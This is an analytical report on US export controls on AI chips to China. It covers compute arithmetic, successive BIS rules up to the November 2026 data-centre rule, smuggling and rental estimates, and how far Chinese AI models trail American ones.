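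Some American analysts think reassuring allies would serve Washington better than keeping the threat. *Why the United States Needs Europe in Order to Win the Technology Race* (Bosticco, 2026) argues that the United States should give its allies a stake in new technology instead of exploiting their dependence, because Europe helps produce American technology as well as buying it. Clayton and colleagues likewise find that a dominant supplier can gain by limiting its own freedom to act. Reiners points out that the Trump administration already accepts part of this reasoning for China, having relaxed chip controls on the country in 2025 for fear of handing the market to Huawei.

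## How chip controls are meant to limit a rival's AI

Supporters of controls on chip exports to China expect that, with fewer advanced chips, Chinese developers would have less computing power, so they would train smaller models, run fewer experiments and use fewer AI agents. They expect this to leave China's army and economy weaker than they would otherwise have been. Each step depends on conditions that may not hold.

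### From fewer chips to smaller models

The size of a training run is a simple product:

operations = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time

Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A developer that runs 100,000 of them for 90 days at 40% of full speed gets about 300 trillion trillion operations. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take 900 days, and the model would be out of date before it was finished. The developer would probably settle for a run one-tenth as large.

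This assumes that the developer is limited by its supply of chips and can't replace the missing ones from another source. If it is short of electricity, data or good engineers instead, losing some of its chips may make little difference.

A model trained with a tenth of the computing power is worse, but by much less than a factor of ten. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that a developer with less computing power should shrink the model and its training data by about the same factor, which is roughly three for a tenfold cut. Earlier work by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI implies that a tenfold cut raises the standard measure of a model's prediction error by about 12%. That difference might separate a model that can finish a day's programming from one that gets stuck after an hour, but there is no reliable formula for predicting what a model can do from its prediction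 error.

Researchers also use chips to test ideas before a large training run. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs used only a small part of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and that experiments used most of the rest. A laboratory with a tenth of the chips can test about a tenth as many ideas at the same scale, so it will probably find good methods more slowly unless it can copy them from others.

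The last step, from weaker AI to a weaker country, is the hardest to measure. An army gains from a better model only if it has usable data, trained staff and commanders willing to act on the results. Factories and banks need time to reorganise their work, so a country with slightly worse models could get more out of them than a rival that is slow to adopt better ones.

### Running models as well as training them

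A developer trains a model once but needs chips every time somebody uses it. Producing one token takes roughly two operations for each parameter the model uses, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token. An H200 working at a quarter of its 8-bit speed could produce about 2,500 tokens a second, enough for 100 agents each writing 25 tokens a second. On these assumptions, 100,000 chips could run ten million agents, and 10,000 chips could run one million. Long documents would lower both numbers because they take up memory.

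With a tenth of the chips, a country can run only a tenth as many AI agents, while a model trained with a tenth of the computing power is only somewhat worse. This is the main reason advocates of controls now care about running models as much as about training them. If agents can write software, search for security flaws or do research, the number a country can run at once matters in the way the size of its workforce does. A country that stole the best American model would still need chips to use it widely.

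Training now also involves running the model a lot, because in reinforcement learning it attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that worked. Many models also use more computing power on hard questions by reasoning at length before they answer.

But running models is harder to restrict. A large training run usually needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, while copies of a finished model can run in separate buildings and on weaker chips. When running a model, memory speed can matter more than calculating speed because the chip must read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. At one byte per parameter, the model above takes up 100 gigabytes. An H200 reads 4,800 gigabytes a second, so it can read the whole model 48 times a second. It can serve many users with each pass, but ordinarily can't give any one of them more than 48 tokens a second.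 The H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, has 15% of the H200's total processing performance (TPP) but reads memory 83% as fast, so it is rather good for running models despite being poor for training.

### How the rules fit together

BIS has written rules for four ways a Chinese company can get computing power: importing finished chips, making chips in China, having its own designs made at a foreign factory, and renting someone else's chips.

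For imports, BIS sorts chips mainly by TPP. The legal definition starts from multiply-adds, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Each multiply-add counts as two operations. An H100 can do about 270,000 of them on 16-bit numbers in one tick of its clock, which ticks 1.83 billion times a second:

270,000 × 1.83 billion = about 495 trillion multiply-adds a second

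495 × 2 × 16 = a TPP of about 15,800

If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, BIS counts the highest score. It ignores the doubled speeds that manufacturers often advertise, which a chip reaches only when it can skip numbers that are zero.

The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips with a performance score of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both tests. Nvidia slowed its connection and sold the modified chip to China as the A800, then did the same with the H100, renamed the H800. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test, which brought the slowed chips under the controls.

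The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 4,000, below the limit, and a buyer could join four of them together. But each quarter would have the same density as the whole chip, about 19, and the rule covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier of controls began at a TPP of 2,400 for many chips, and Nvidia gave the H20 a TPP of about 2,370.

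The H20 showed that a limit on calculation alone can miss a chip's fast memory. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set limits on both. Officials review applications to sell a chip to China case by case if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Otherwise, they presume denial.

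| Chip | TPP (approximate) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Below both limits of January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

Limits on a single chip don't restrict how many chips a buyer can acquire, so the January rule adds a cap. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. If American customers had received a million H200s, China and Macau could receive up to 500,000. That is ten times the basic quota that the abandoned Diffusion Rule set for a country in its middle group. The seller must also certify that Chinese orders won't delay American ones, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment.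 Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The easier licence review applies only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for its data centre in Malaysia, officials still deny the licence by default.

Restricting chip imports gives China a reason to make its own, so the October 2022 rule also covered the machines and expertise that advanced chip factories need. The Netherlands and Japan, home to several of the main toolmakers, added similar controls in 2023. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell China its most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Older machines can also make fairly advanced chips, but they need more steps and usually produce more defective chips. This control works only if the toolmaking countries keep cooperating and China is slow to build replacement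 machines.

High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in an AI chip, gives Washington another chokepoint. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. A Chinese factory that can make a good processor still can't build a competitive AI chip without this memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) placed the memory under export controls that December, with a threshold low enough to cover every type then in production.

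The foreign direct product rule applies these limits to factories in Asia. The December 2024 rule expanded that coverage to include more chipmaking machines built abroad and sales to certain listed Chinese firms. It exempted machines from Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls.

Foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, pose a different problem because customers can hide their identity. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made processor inside a Huawei AI product, although Huawei had been unable to order from TSMC legally for years. In January 2025 BIS told foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. One way to do so was to confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption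 when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is in a country to which AI chip exports require a licence.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until November, renting was the easiest of the four routes. Since 2023, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary had needed a licence to buy advanced chips, wherever it was located, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But the subsidiary could rent the same chips from a neighbouring company, because BIS opinions from 2009 and 2014 on remote use also covered computing power, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

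Under the new rule, BIS still doesn't treat the rental itself as an export. But anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or an embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* listed 22 embargoed countries when the Diffusion Rule came out, including China, Russia, Iran and Zimbabwe.

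Computing power counts as significant above a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 each. For Blackwell B200s the number is about 333, and it will keep falling as chips improve unless BIS raises the limit. A hall with 760 H100s needs roughly a megawatt of electricity, far less than the largest AI data centres use, but it can do serious work. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million hours of chip time on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. A company with 760 H100s could repeat that run in about five months, though it would have little computing power left for the kind of experiments that preceded it. Under the earlier assumptions about agents, 760 H200s could run about 76,000 agents.

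An operator can't escape the limit just by spreading chips over several buildings. BIS adds together the chips in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Ten sites with 700 chips each would count as 7,000 chips if they were linked, but each would stay below the limit if they were separate. The definition therefore restricts training models more tightly than running them. Training one large model across separate sites would be very hard, but a Chinese company could still run a copy of a finished model at each.

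The control also applies after a chip is sold. If a Thai operator bought its chips for local customers and later rents a large block to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change of use, even if it bought the chips second-hand. The usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts does not apply, so a controlled chip remains controlled inside a foreign-made server. Operators and exporters have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

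Officials will decide these applications case by case, so how far the rule reduces Chinese access will depend on how many they approve. BIS says it exempted recommendation systems because they don't pose the same threat to national security. But chips used to recommend videos can often train or run a language model too, so an operator has to know what its customer is doing with them. The rule concerns chips in overseas data centres, so on its face it leaves a Chinese company free to rent chips in Virginia.

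Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a separate licence even if no Chinese company will use them. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The exemption for American companies depends on reports, which Stan says are due monthly, and covers only this destination licence. An American cloud company in Malaysia would still need permission to rent more than the limit to a Chinese customer.

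| Date | What the rule requires or allows |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Deadline for qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit need a licence to continue |

An operator that misses the February deadline may "face future export restrictions". That threat matters most to companies that plan to expand. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable, and the 2009 and 2014 opinions give operators an obvious argument for contesting them.

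The research firm SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may move training to China and run their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would make sense under a rule that treats separate small sites leniently, and it would give the laboratories another reason to want the H200s that the January rule lets them apply for.

### What a lead would be worth

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that America should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. The controls on China followed three weeks later. Simple arithmetic shows how an advantage in chips might become a lead in time.

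Suppose the computing power behind leading models grows fourfold a year, and better methods triple what developers can do with a given amount. Those are roughly the rates Epoch AI estimated in 2024. Together they make effective computing power grow twelvefold a year. Epoch AI's estimates also imply that the United States has acquired about seven times as much computing power as China since 2022. If Chinese developers use equally good methods and the ratio stays the same, they trail by t years, where

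12^t = 7, so t = log 7 ÷ log 12 = 0.78

That is about nine months, at the top of the range David Sacks gave in June. If tighter controls cut China to a twentieth of the American level, the lag would grow to only about fourteen months. National totals are a crude guide to what each country's best laboratory can do, but the calculation shows why even severe controls may delay China by months rather than decades.

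Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in January 2025 that a lead of months could be decisive, because AI systems that help build better AI systems might make it last. That is possible only if the leader can keep its new methods to itself. In the calculation above, faster progress in methods that both sides share shortens the lag. At hundredfold growth a year, a sevenfold advantage in chips gives a lead of only five months. People who make Amodei's argument therefore have as much reason to care about stolen methods and model weights as about smuggled chips.

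The military argument depends less on who is first. In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security lists weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation as uses that large amounts of computing power could support. Cyber operations fit the argument best, because an attacker with more AI agents can search more networks at once. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about thirty organisations. This is evidence that AI agents are useful for spying, but controls on chips for China would not have stopped the attacks, because the group was using an American model.

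Some people who worry about AI safety want a lead for another reason. A country nine months ahead can spend several of those months testing a dangerous model and still be first. It may also be able to offer a rival chips in return for verified limits on dangerous AI, which are easier to check if they apply to large data centres rather than software. But a lead over China gives an American company time to be careful only if its American competitors also wait. Chinese leaders might also see the controls as an attempt to hold their country down, and become less willing to sign an agreement. Supplying chips as a reward would loosen the controls, so Washington would have to value the agreement more than the lead.

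### Doing without the best chips

Better methods weaken any control on the quantity of chips because they let developers do more with each one. If they triple what each chip can do every year, China could make up a sevenfold shortage in about 21 months without acquiring any new chips, and would then match today's American models. Advocates answer that American developers would have moved on by then, since the same methods work on their larger supply. That answer is good if the aim is to stay ahead, but weaker if the aim is to keep a rival from gaining a particular capability, such as help with designing a biological weapon. In that case, controls can only delay the danger while others prepare defences.

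China could also use weaker chips in larger numbers. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* in 2025 that stacking and clustering chips could make up for the weakness of each one. Matching the TPP of 100,000 H100s would take about 670,000 chips like the H20, which would draw roughly 270 megawatts instead of 70. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost around $140 million a year, compared with about $3 billion to buy the H100s. Connecting so many chips also wastes some of their speed. The need for money and electricity alone probably wouldn't stop a determined government, but the difficulty of getting 670,000 chips might, which is why controls on chipmaking machines and memory matter so much to the argument.

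Many weapons need very little computing power. A drone that recognises a tank runs a small model on a small chip. Ukrainian officials reported in 2025 that a Russian attack drone contained a Jetson Orin, a module Nvidia makes for robots. The most powerful version of that module has a TPP of about 1,100, far below the limits for AI chips. Lowering those limits enough to cover the module would mean requiring export licences for parts used in cars and factory robots.

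Even for heavier work, an army doesn't have to bear an equal share of a shortage. If controls cut China's computing power by half, Beijing could still give its armed forces everything they asked for and leave civilian users such as shops and film studios short. Military AI would then suffer mostly through the civilian economy, because commercial laboratories would train weaker models and have fewer good ones to offer the army. That effect would be slow, and smallest in systems the military had already built. It would be larger for uses that could absorb almost any number of chips, such as cyber operations and weapons research by millions of AI agents.

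## What the controls have done to Chinese AI

Estimates give China about a tenth of the world's AI computing power but put its best models less than a year behind the American ones, and only a few months behind on some measures. Supporters of export controls tend to cite China's small share of computing power, while critics cite how close its models are. Chinese companies also use many chips that the controls were supposed to deny them.

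### How much computing power China has

Researchers add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. They divide each chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s and an H20 as 0.15. The conversion leaves out memory, so it undervalues the H20 for running models. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) notes that chips can improve much more at running models than their raw speed suggests, so the conversion may undervalue the newest American systems too.

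Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Its figures imply that China had made or legally bought about 1.2 million of them, and smuggled chips probably brought China's total to about 1.9 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million, so these three American developers may have had about twice as much computing power as all of China.

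Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so the customs records that Epoch uses show where most of them go first. The records are less reliable once a server moves on to another country. China has 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. If China had the same number of chips at the world's average quality, its share of computing power would nearly double. That difference is a rough measure of how much computing power China loses by using weaker chips, though Chinese companies would probably have bought some of Huawei's chips even without the controls.

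In September, Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave figures more favorable to China, putting its share of global computing capacity at 21% and the United States' share at 46% (Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). He seems to have meant computing of all kinds, so his figures don't necessarily conflict with Epoch's.

Individual data centres also differ greatly in size. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) reports that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, based on satellite images, company statements and a model of the cooling equipment. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, more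 than twice what a B200 and its share of the server need for the same calculating speed (less than 0.9 kilowatts).

### What Chinese developers say about shortages

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. He said American laboratories could devote enormous computing power to research, while his team used most of its computing power to serve customers. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) described Chinese technology leaders in general as lowering expectations that month.

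Lin's complaint matches what advocates of controls predicted and suggests that a shortage will hurt a laboratory's next model more than its current one.

Replacing Nvidia's chips has also caused delays. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. A year later Meituan, a food delivery company, claimed to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether the claim is technically plausible, along with leaked remarks by Liang about Huawei's hardware. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese chips can now be used to train large models, though there may still be too few of them.

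Chinese developers have reasons to stress a chip shortage, since it excuses weaker models and strengthens their requests to Beijing for support. American laboratories complain about a lack of chips too. Brookings blames China's shortage on limited capital as well as the controls. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. On those budgets, Alibaba would have far fewer chips than Microsoft even without the controls, though it might have planned to spend more if it could have bought the best chips.

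Prices are better evidence of a chip shortage than complaints are. Smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). One dealer reportedly got $103 million for chips that cost about $50 million new. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if they could get enough chips legally. The controls work like a tax on these buyers. If chips make up 60% of the cost of a data centre, doubling their price raises the total cost by 60%, and a fixed budget buys over a third less computing power.

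### How far the best Chinese models trail

Most published comparisons are between open-weight and closed models. They also roughly compare China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the leading open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

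Other measures range from two to ten months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares each record-setting open model with the first closed model to get the same score on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. By mid-2026 the lag was between 2 and 3.5 months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 after 2.2 months. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested V4 Pro in spring 2026 and put it about eight months behind. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had estimated that open models were four to eight months behind.

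Part of the disagreement comes from whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4–6 months where the questions are public and 8–10 months where they are private. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and they have a strong incentive to tune it for the scores that customers look up. Private tests are therefore probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

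Even the trend in the gap depends on the measure. On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap was widest, at nearly ten months, when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, it was smallest around the release of R1 a month later. R1 was V3 with extra training in reasoning, so a new method from a single company could change the apparent lag by months.

*US vs China*, an unsigned collection of statistics, cites a much-quoted Stanford figure that puts the best Chinese model 2.7 percentage points behind the best American one, down from at least 17.5 points in 2023. The figure is based on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Voters ask many everyday questions that both models answer well, so a small gap on Arena is weak evidence of how the models compare on a week-long programming task.

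The gap between American and Chinese models can change quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, and it was leading the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index on 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* But on 9 November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which raised the record on Epoch's index from 169 to 174, adding 5 points to an American lead that had averaged 8. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max followed in mid-November. Alibaba claims that it rivals the best American models but has not released the weights, so comparisons of open-weight models leave it out and may exaggerate China's lag. Comparisons of models on general sale understate the lag when an American developer reserves its strongest model for a few customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

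A lag of a few months has not kept dangerous abilities out of Chinese models. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It developed the attacks on its own from security fixes that had not yet reached users. The test took place offline, and the researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome.

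### Megaspeed and the smuggling cases

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS already considered smuggling an established fact, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised by The Decoder. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) compares the two statements and argues that Nvidia's business never required it to know where its chips ended up. Huang said in his written statement that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, which leaves open whether the company should have been more suspicious.

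Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the hearing, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). It rented chips in South-East Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. American officials suspect that it also sent some to China. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

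Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it found there. Huang has said the company counted every one. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The Justice Department has taken over the investigation from the Commerce Department, so an independent count may eventually show whether all the chips are accounted for.

The case became a scandal in November 2026, when Huang admitted an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of being a Chinese spy. He lost his post that month but was chief executive again by the time of the Senate hearing, where he said that he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information. The affair explains much of the political anger, but it does not show where the missing chips went.

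In the largest criminal case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok company, OBON, reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of the servers. Grunewald points out that these would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation.

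According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites, Moonshot, a leading developer, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the filings. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such traces may show that a developer used the chips, but not where, and Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwells in Malaysia until the November rule.

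Authorities have mostly caught smugglers after the chips were gone. Epoch notes that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, concluded in September that restricted chips were still reaching China, including its universities. Nvidia has since created a chief compliance officer position and introduced software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. Policymakers are also considering requirements to verify where chips are, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Knowing sooner that a server had left Malaysia would help investigators, but they would still need the receiving country's cooperation to get it back.

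### How many restricted chips reached China

Epoch's list of alleged cases through 2025 adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 of these and Megaspeed for 111,000, so most of the total comes from two unproven cases. If Nvidia is right that nothing is missing at Megaspeed, the total falls to about 171,000. A case that ended in a plea deal covered only 1,776 chips.

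Epoch used two methods to account for smuggling that nobody has noticed. The first starts from the alleged cases, discounts them for false claims and chips that never arrived, and assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of the total. This gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for deals that bypass dealers. This gives about 700,000. Reporters can count the dealers because selling these chips is legal within China, so dealers advertise.

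Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. If the central estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch considered detection rates from 10% to 80%.

Trade statistics provide separate evidence on smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Some of that gap may not be smuggling, because countries record trade differently. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, explain that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. A Taiwanese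 server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan and in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia.

Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis use prices to tell AI servers from ordinary ones. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary servers. They estimate the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips.

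SemiAnalysis also has the highest overall figure. Patel, Doug and colleagues wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (12 November 2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, excluding the weaker chips Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. An AI chip, with its share of the server and cooling, needs about 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would supply roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives "up to 1.5 million", which would allow only one kilowatt per chip.

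If all those chips were H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, there would be 1.1 million of them. If they were all B200s at 2 kilowatts each, they would be equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. That is near the top of Epoch's range, but SemiAnalysis's estimate may include most of an additional year of smuggling. The firm tracks the production and destination of chips and sells the results to subscribers, so outsiders can't check the whole calculation.

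| Estimate | Period | Amount | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips (20,000 to 800,000) | Dealers multiplied by sales |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) | CNAS figure projected forward |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Alleged cases, and dealers multiplied by sales |
| Juniewicz | 2024–25 | About $3 billion through Malaysia | Trade statistics |
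| Nanos and colleagues | 2026 | At least $11 billion | Trade statistics and prices |
| Patel and colleagues | Not given | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Private tracking of chip shipments |

The first three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk and Epoch both built on the work for CNAS. Tavenner's figure of over 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 is close to Epoch's count of 466,000 and may well come from it. The trade statistics are more independent and also suggest smuggling worth billions of dollars. On this evidence, Huang's statement of May 2025 was wrong, whichever estimate is most accurate.

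### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies may have got more computing power by renting than by smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be using from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents through cloud companies. The range is wide because cloud providers don't publish how much Chinese companies use. The upper end is hard to believe, since it is more than four times all the computing power inside China, but even the lower end matches Epoch's central estimate for smuggling.

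Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the computing power available to China. That fits the low end of the rental range, 670,000 H100-equivalents. Adding those to the 1.9 million inside China gives nearly 2.6 million, of which about 1.3 million would be smuggled or rented.

Patel and colleagues, who argue against strict limits on renting chips, point out that Washington can at least monitor the users of rented chips and cut them off. But a Chinese laboratory that trains a model on rented chips in Johor gets the same model it would have got by training in Beijing, and it keeps the weights if the contract ends.

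Early reactions to the November rule suggest that the rental business was large. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since then, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, Nanos and colleagues write, and banks have suspended loans for some projects there. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips.

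### Why the model gap is hard to explain

By the earlier calculation, America's sevenfold advantage in computing power should put it about nine months ahead. An eight-month lag would imply an advantage of about five to one, and a four-month lag little more than two to one. Chinese models are therefore somewhat better than China's share of the chips would suggest, and there are several possible explanations.

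Leakage could account for part of it. The United States had about 14.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on its 72% share of Epoch's world total. If Chinese companies rented 670,000 in addition to the 1.9 million in China, the expected lag would fall to a little over eight months. They would have to rent about 4.4 million to bring it down to four months. Leakage could therefore explain the gap that the US government measured in spring, but it probably can't explain the smaller gaps on public benchmarks by itself.

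Copying could help explain those. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. A developer that learns from a finished model can skip many of the experiments its maker had to run. Copied models might also do better on familiar questions than on new ones, which would fit the wider gap on private tests. But training on public test questions would have the same effect.

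Chinese developers may also use their chips more efficiently. If so, the controls may have encouraged some of the progress that now offsets them, because a shortage gives engineers a strong reason to save computing power. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so American laboratories can adopt them too.

Another possibility is that the controls are working slowly. Nvidia could legally sell China the A800 and H800 until October 2023, and Chinese laboratories kept using them long afterwards. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the controls may have more effect as training runs grow. Matching a cluster of 100,000 B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Each year the world adds about 2.5 times as much AI computing power as it did the year before, so a country that keeps adding the same amount soon falls behind. But RAND made this argument in May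 2025, and an average lag of four months in 2026 does not yet suggest that the gap is widening.

RAND also argues that America's main advantage is the number of AI workers it can run, which comparisons of the best models don't measure. But China already uses AI on an enormous scale. Li reports that the research institute of China Telecom, a state-owned company, predicts the country will process 100 quadrillion tokens in 2026. That is about 3.2 billion a second, which would take about 1.3 million H200s at the 2,500 tokens a second assumed earlier for one H200 running a large model. The real number is probably much lower, because many of the tokens are text that models read, which takes less computation than writing, and many users need only small models. A comparable total for the United States would be a better test of RAND's argument than another benchmark.

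| Explanation for the small gap | What one would expect to see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chips don't limit Chinese developers | Ordinary prices and no complaints of shortage | Against: smuggled chips sell for up to twice the normal price |
| Leakage is large | Developers that rent abroad fall behind when renting stops | Several estimates of large leakage; the effect of the November rule is not yet visible |
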